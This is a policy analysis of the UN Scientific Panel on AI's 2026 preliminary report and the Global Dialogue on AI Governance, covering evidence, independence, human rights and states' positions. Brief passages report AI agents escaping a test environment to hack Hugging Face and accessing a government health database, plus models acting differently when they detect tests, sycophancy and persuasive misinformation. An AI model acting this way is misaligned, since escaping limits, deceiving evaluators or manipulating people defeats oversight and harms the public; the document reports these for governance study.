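The Panel elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. It first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa told reporters at the United Nations launch that the members had written the report in "about a month and a half".

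She also described the findings as "the minimum we all agree on". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes more cautiously that its report reflects a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. Consensus tends to filter out the most contested claims, but readers cannot tell which of the remaining claims some members doubted.

UN staff had a larger part in the process than some governments had wanted. Oweke reports that states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on expertise from across the UN, but the Panel lists that office as the secretariat's coordinator. Three editors from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the Panel on content. Two of the nine UN rapporteurs came from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), which gave it a working connection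 to the Panel that the resolution had not provided. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder, gave money or other support.

### The main findings

The report's seven chapters cover AI science; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance. Its central warning is that AI's abilities are growing faster than governments can measure or manage them. The Panel says this creates an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act too late if they wait for firm evidence or rely on poor evidence if they act early.

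The Panel supports the claim about speed with test results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The data end in May 2026, so they understate what AI could do by the end of the year. The Panel adds that test scores can mislead, because models may have memorised answers or may behave differently when they detect a test. It also reports that developers design most safety tests of their own models and choose much of what governments see.

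Control over AI is highly concentrated. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 per cent, and all other countries share the rest. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. Meanwhile, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

The benefits depend heavily on local conditions. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and it prevented blindness because clinics could treat the patients it identified. In a Turkish trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students, an ordinary chatbot improved scores on practice exercises by 48 per cent, but its users later did worse on a test taken without it. A tutoring version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent and reduced the harm to later test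 results.

The Panel cites evidence that employment fell by about 15 per cent in relative terms among young US workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. It declines to draw a general conclusion, which is reasonable given how far the studies differ.

The Panel plans to add thematic briefs on pressing subjects, such as the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The Panel's first comprehensive report will be published in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

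### Human rights, information and democracy

Resolution 79/325 lists human rights among the Dialogue's subjects but does not mention them in the Panel's mandate. The Panel still gave them a summary section and a chapter. The chapter deals mostly with persuasion and false information, and its main argument is that governments should worry less about individual pieces of content and more about the systems that produce and spread them. For example, a regulator would spend less effort ordering platforms to delete fake videos and more examining why platforms showed them to millions of people, or how companies trained their chatbots to persuade.

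Several findings support this. Further training can make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the instructions a user or company gives it can add another 27 per cent. Raters judged 15 to 40 per cent of the claims from models optimised this way likely to be misinformation, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones. One such model moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points in an experiment. Small open models can match the largest ones after suitable training, so the technique is cheap. A study covering 37 countries found that language models describe countries with tighter media control more favourably, which suggests that state propaganda reaches the models through their training data.

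The Panel identifies three effects on public debate. People gradually lose the ability to tell true from false. Dishonest officials gain what researchers call the "liar's dividend", because a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim it is a deepfake. Large volumes of AI-generated posts can make an unpopular view look widely shared.

There is less evidence from real elections. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024, which is few for a period with so many elections, although they surely missed some. In one case, callers used a cloned voice of a sitting head of state to discourage people from voting in a primary. The Panel also cites Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election. The Panel attributes the annulment to digital interference, but acknowledges that the matter is still in legal dispute and the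 role of the platform's algorithm is contested. Elsewhere, it admits that scientists do not yet understand how individual conversations with AI add up to effects on society. The chapter's description of "foundational threats to democratic society" is therefore a judgement about where the trends lead, and goes beyond what the studies measured.

The chapter's claim that 99 per cent of deepfake videos target women and girls needs correcting. An earlier passage makes a similar claim only about deepfake pornography, and that narrower claim is far more plausible because many deepfakes impersonate male politicians.

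The Panel reports that AI lets governments and companies monitor every person in a population. It finds that biased systems often harm women, children and racial minorities. It also reports that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes.

The Panel also finds that many systems that make decisions about people are too opaque for courts to hold anyone accountable. A welfare claimant wrongly flagged by software faces this problem. The Panel describes human rights due diligence and impact assessments as established tools for reducing such risks, and cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities that produced a practical method for assessments. The World Council of Churches' *AI accountability before or after the fact* criticizes the Panel for stressing accountability without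 identifying mechanisms for it. This criticism overlooks these tools, but the Panel does not show which of them have led to a remedy for anyone. Its mandate would allow it to investigate this, and it lists the effectiveness of governance instruments among its evidence gaps.

The chapter's human rights analysis is limited. It names the relevant treaty articles in a box on elections but does not apply the four-part test for restricting rights. That omission matters to its main argument because a government could use a power to regulate "persuasion" against its critics. The chapter also calls the move from content to systems the "most urgent governance shift required", which is hard to distinguish from a policy recommendation.

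### Independence and working methods

At the launch, a reporter suggested that decades of neutral description had not produced enough action on climate change, and asked whether the Panel should make recommendations. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted", citing the political wrangling over IPCC summaries. Ressa said the approach made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

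McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the Panel's work can be non-political, because choosing what counts as a risk or an opportunity involves political assumptions. He also sees a contradiction between the Panel's warnings about concentrated power and its support for spreading AI quickly, which would bring the dominant companies more customers. The Panel warns that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over them. It says a proposed global fund for AI may help, but doesn't consider that the dominant companies might supply the fund's computing power.

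Members' employers are a more direct concern. Oweke counts four of the forty members who work primarily for large US technology firms, and he doubts that the Panel can be fully protected from the industry. The Panel replies that its members serve in a personal capacity and have each promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. This promise does not remove the ordinary reluctance to criticise an employer. The report does not obviously favour the industry, given its findings on concentration and companies' control of safety tests, but outsiders cannot check for subtler effects without published disclosures.

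The Panel's working rules are also vague. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a loose resolution out of expediency. When the Panel was appointed, the United Kingdom urged its members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they decided. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) reports that, a week earlier, participants had asked for clear rules on authorship, review and decisions. The preliminary report gives the number of meetings but explains none of these procedures.

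Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* makes a related criticism, that nobody can tell whether a topic is prominent because of the evidence or because of who sat on the Panel. It does not question the members' integrity. The article also argues that the Panel undervalues laws already in force, such as the EU AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. The Panel's defence is that the report is preliminary and that wider consultation with outside experts will follow. This excuses the short preparation better than it excuses the failure to explain why topics were given prominence, since that explanation would have taken only a page.

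### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that began before the Panel existed. Its first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024), had contributions from 75 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The experts too had full control over the content. The Panel relies on the 2026 edition for some of its central points, including the evidence dilemma.

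The Panel argues that existing assessments are limited by geography, subject or lack of continuity, and that it is the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI regularly. This is a fair answer to the concern about duplication for much of the report, because the safety report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the Panel also covers farming, schools, neglected languages and the position of countries that build no AI. The two reports overlap most on advanced AI risks. Carnegie had recommended several complementary assessments, in which governments' involvement would set the UN's apart. Since states kept governments at a distance from the Panel, it has to distinguish itself by its wider membership and subject matter.

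### Who is responsible in the Panel's definition of AI

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who make AI. He compares the definition with those of the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Definition | Objectives | Mentions design? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Yes |
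| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| The Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | No |

The Panel writes that AI systems "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks such language presents companies' choices as the behaviour of an independent machine. His best example is the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning excessive flattery and agreement. Companies trained the chatbots on human ratings, which encouraged agreeable answers, and then chose to release the chatbots. He fears that countries without their own AI researchers will copy the Panel's framing into policy and overlook who is accountable.

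Salvaggio exaggerates when he writes that the people responsible are "effectively absent from the report". The Panel states that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio himself quotes its finding that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. At the launch, two weeks before his article, Bengio had said that AI "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". Salvaggio also attributes models' deception to the prompts developers gave them. But models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, and describing that behaviour need not excuse anyone. A drug company, for example, can be liable for a side effect it did not foresee.

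The wording still matters for human rights, because people can claim a right only against someone who has a duty to respect it. Like the Panel's definition, the EU's does not mention human objectives, but the AI Act separately assigns duties to the companies that provide and use AI systems. A government that adopted the Panel's definition would also have to assign such duties separately.

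## The Global Dialogue and the dispute over the UN's role in AI

The Panel supplies evidence about AI, and the Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss what to do about it. Resolution 79/325 created both in August 2025. It gave the Dialogue no power to make rules, and governments disagree about whether the UN should ever go beyond discussion.

### What the Dialogue may do

The UN General Assembly gave the Dialogue seven subjects:

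- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in countries' capacity
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the compatibility of different governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The discussions are meant to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to help close digital divides. Human rights are therefore one topic in a forum whose stated purpose is development, and governments that would rather discuss computing power can do so within the agenda. The Dialogue's mandate, like the Panel's, excludes military AI.

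The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary of the meeting. Governments do not negotiate the summary, so it can include views that some of them dislike, but it does not commit them to anything.

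### The first session in Geneva

The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States had publicly opposed it in the Security Council the day before.

Six months of consultations preceded the first full session and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

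Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the session on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Some accounts give a higher number of countries, up to all 193 member states, but the UN's page on the Dialogue also gives 163. About 30 governments therefore sent no delegation, although the forum's main claim to authority is that it is open to all of them.

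The co-chairs grouped the seven subjects into four clusters: AI's opportunities and implications; AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights, together with transparency, accountability and human oversight. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), António Guterres opened the meeting by naming similar priorities, including safety, human rights, capacity and transparency.

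OHCHR and the World Bank organised the human rights session, and the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights* provides an automatic transcript. Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, compared AI with new medicines, which go through 10 to 15 years of trials and review before they reach patients. He reminded governments that human rights law is already binding. His definition of human oversight, which is more precise than the Compact's, requires an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to change a system's decisions, and the power to stop it. A welfare caseworker who has two minutes for each fraud alert would not meet that standard.

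Speakers disagreed about whether existing law is enough. Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, said the principles are well established but implementation and accountability are missing. Morocco's minister thought existing rights seemed insufficient. She argued that law works well against external harms, but that nobody can easily measure or even perceive how a manipulative algorithm changes a child's mind. She pointed to a Chilean proposal for "cognitive rights". Each is right about a different kind of harm. A claimant whose benefits stop can prove her loss and needs a working appeal, while a teenager whom a chatbot has gradually persuaded may have no evidence to bring to a court.

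### How states spoke about human rights

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, concludes that countries are divided over the need for a human-rights-based approach to AI. It finds no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye, Japan, and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI "grounded in international human rights law".

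However, Uruguay mentioned human rights in its own statement but left them out of the one it delivered for the Group of 77's 134 countries. The omission reflects what the bloc's members can agree on, and several of them may individually want more. The joint statement also calls transparency, human oversight, safeguards against discrimination and respect for international law "essential". Like many early submissions to the Compact, it addresses matters covered by human rights law without using the term "human rights".

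### What the co-chairs' summary kept

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The third is that human rights, and especially the protection of children from harm by AI, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle".

Five civil society coalitions had told the co-chairs in July what they wanted the summary to include. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) lists their requests, and comparing them with the summary shows how much of the rights agenda the co-chairs treated as common ground.

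| What the coalitions asked for | What the four areas of convergence contain |
|---|---|
| A statement that human rights law already applies to designing, selling and using AI | Human rights, but no mention of law |
| Human rights due diligence and impact assessments by states and companies | Nothing |
| Bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring | Nothing |
| Cooperation on legal liability for AI harms | Nothing |
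| Attention to harms linked to gender, age and disability | Children only |
| A real part for civil society | "Multistakeholder engagement" |

If a request is missing from the four points, the co-chairs did not present it as broadly shared among participants. It may still appear in the summary's longer account of the debates.

The summary also uses a weaker verb than the Compact. In the Compact, states promised to "uphold" human rights law throughout a technology's life cycle, whereas the summary says only that human rights must be "considered". An agency can consider privacy and then override it. The summary does not replace the Compact, so the earlier promise stands, but a diplomat who wants weaker wording in 2027 now has a recent UN text to quote. The summary and the EJIL: Talk! analysis conflict less than they appear to, because states agree that human rights matter to AI but disagree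 about whether human rights law should be the basis for governing it.

Children's safety was the easiest point to agree on, and G7 leaders had issued a declaration on it three weeks before the Geneva session. But specific measures can still bring rights into conflict. Spain and Canada told the session about plans to keep under-16s off social networks. Such a ban may protect children from manipulation, but it also restricts their access to information, and platforms may have to check the age of every adult user.

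Civil society groups also worried that the UN was starting again from nothing. In a keynote on 7 July, published as *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Association for Progressive Communications, 2026), Raman Jit Singh Chima said he felt "a bit uneasy" because governments were still working on digital governance when they came under pressure to "leapfrog" to AI. He wanted them to learn from older bodies such as the Internet Governance Forum. The fourth area of convergence partly addresses this by calling for coherence among existing initiatives. But Chima also said that the development of AI "is not inevitable", and none of the four areas mentions that a society might decide not to use AI for some purpose.

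The coalitions also criticized the format, writing that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a role, that discussion of human rights was uneven outside the session devoted to it, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly. They asked the UN to help participants from developing countries get visas.

### The American case against global governance

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* reports that he urged countries to build sovereign AI on American technology instead. In Geneva, a more junior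 White House adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

This position has practical merit. A health ministry that wants AI in its clinics next year will gain more from a working product than from a text that 193 governments spend years negotiating. But the position fails as a criticism of the Dialogue, which has no power to govern anyone.

Kratsios made a better argument in September, when he told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Guterres has since given that concern some basis by proposing much more than a yearly discussion. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November he asked states to use the Panel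 and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods for verifying risks. He also wanted them to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

Recent accidents are evidence against purely national control. In September, the Panel described how a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia can regulate AI at home, but it has little say over how an American company tests its models. A government in that position has a reason to want some international rules to protect its sovereignty.

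### China and the Group of 77

China presents itself as the UN's defender. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and asked for a focus on capacity-building, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". That definition appeals to governments that buy both American and Chinese systems and want to keep access to both. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China is also open to international oversight within the UN.

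China has also built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes it as a body for cooperation that does not make rules, so China can argue that it adds to the UN's work. However, experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and said it seemed concerned more with appearances than with clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open AI models.

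Jia's idea of sovereignty also largely leaves out individuals. It protects a government's freedom to buy a surveillance system but not the people the system monitors.

The Group of 77 and China make the most developed case for a universal forum. They see AI as "first and foremost, a development issue" and warn that the next divide will be over who has "the capacity to shape technology". The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) adds that developing countries risk depending on foreign systems that companies trained on data from those same countries. The Panel's findings on concentrated computing power support both concerns.

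The bloc asked for permanent support for capacity-building, voluntary financing, a Dialogue that turns discussion into practical partnerships, and better coordination within the UN. It argued that principles such as human oversight "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that every country can apply them. This is a good argument for human rights as well as development, because a regulator with no technical staff cannot check whether fraud-detection software discriminates, whatever its government has promised. But the same servers and skills could help a government monitor its critics, and the bloc's statement includes no human rights conditions on the support. The bloc also insisted on "full respect for national sovereignty", a phrase that governments often use to resist outside scrutiny.

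### European and civil society calls for safeguards

The EU wants the UN to build on existing frameworks. Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue* describes a statement in which the EU listed AI-enabled surveillance, manipulative algorithms and gender-based violence among the problems that need attention. In Geneva, the EU warned against a race to the bottom. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, asked for AI governance firmly anchored in human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*.

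The case for starting from human rights law is that states don't need to negotiate it again. The five civil society coalitions called it the essential framework for consensus. Applying its tests, they argued that a use of AI should be prohibited everywhere if nobody can justify it as legal, necessary and proportionate. They cited a 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI as a precedent. Their list of uses to prohibit includes AI systems that enable lethal force, though the Dialogue cannot discuss military uses of these systems.

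In the summer of 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Those obligations cover many of the decisions about people that matter most for human rights. This makes Europe's case harder to argue, because a government that finds due diligence too burdensome can now cite the EU's own delay.

### The UN as convener, and the US-China route

Many analysts want the UN to bring countries together without regulating. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's advantage over the G7 and other clubs is that every country takes part on formally equal terms. It concedes that universal participation also makes agreement harder, and that a text everyone accepts may contain very little. One expert in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised compared the UN to an orchestra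 conductor, who coordinates the players but doesn't play their instruments.

In Geneva, this approach was called the "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) likens it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's civil aviation agency and the World Health Organization. These bodies have very different powers. The climate panel assesses research, the aviation agency adopts technical standards, and the health organisation can adopt binding regulations. Supporters of a convening role would need to say which of these they have in mind.

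Schoemaker, of the United Nations University, suggests peer review as a middle course. In the Universal Periodic Review, for example, states publicly examine each other's human rights records. States cannot be forced to follow the recommendations, but he argues that such reviews have changed governments' behaviour. The civil society coalitions also want states to account for their AI policies in that process. Of all the proposals, using the review this way would do most for human rights without a new treaty or institution, because states already take part in it.

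Meanwhile, the United States and China have begun to deal with each other directly. In September 2026 they reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

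The United States and China can act faster than 193 governments, and they host most of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. A direct channel could stop one of them from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. But no other country takes part in these talks, and neither do the people whom AI systems harm. The bilateral and UN routes may also depend on each other. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

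### The Global Fund for AI

The Compact asked only for options for financing AI capacity in developing countries. The current proposal is a $3 billion fund, 30 times the target that negotiators dropped from the Compact. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, it would give each about $22 million. That could pay for trained regulators, better data and a share of regional computing centres, but would not let a country build models that compete with the leading ones.

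Funding depends on donors. Schoemaker still described the fund as a proposal in September 2026, and the Group of 77 had called for voluntary financing in July without naming a donor or an amount. The support that governments and a foundation gave to the Panel's first report was for a separate task. The UN also has a capacity-building network, with centres nominated in more than 20 countries, but Schoemaker writes that the means of helping poorer delegations to take part exist only "thinly". Equal standing at the UN has little practical value for governments that cannot afford to send anyone to the negotiations.

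### The second Dialogue and the 2027 review

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel's next annual report will inform the meeting.

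Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors because Resolution 79/325 requires them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The resolution does not define a common understanding, which could be a short list of topics or a text negotiated word by word. Other stakeholders can contribute, but the agreement will be among governments. The Center on International Cooperation notes in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first co-chairs acknowledged continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". López and Tammsaar could write the human rights wording themselves, but such wording will now need the consent of governments that left human rights out of their own statements.

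These understandings will feed into the high-level review of the Compact in September 2027, where the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Some of the experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion believed that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session. The resolution is less clear, because it provides for the Dialogue to meet "annually" with no end date but names host events only for 2026 and 2027. The Panel's members serve until early 2029, so without a decision the Panel could have no certain forum in which to present its reports.

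States also have to settle how much the review will cover. A narrow review would assess what governments have done about each of the Compact's paragraphs. Schoemaker thinks the result would be "accurate, uncontested and irrelevant" because so much AI governance now happens elsewhere. He favours a wide review that also assesses initiatives such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, the G7's code of conduct and Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains. Each of these chooses its own members, so countries outside them have nowhere else to question how they are affected. Diplomats appointed by the President of the General Assembly will run the process and may settle its scope before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027.

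Schoemaker is right that a narrow review would miss much of what matters, but he underrates what it could do for human rights. The Compact itself contains the promises on internet shutdowns, due diligence and remedy, and governments have not had to answer for them together. In a wide review, a government with a poor record on shutdowns could spend its speaking time on American export policy. The United States would probably also treat a UN assessment of its alliances as the drift that Kratsios warned about. A wide review would serve human rights better only if it first required each government to report on its existing promises.
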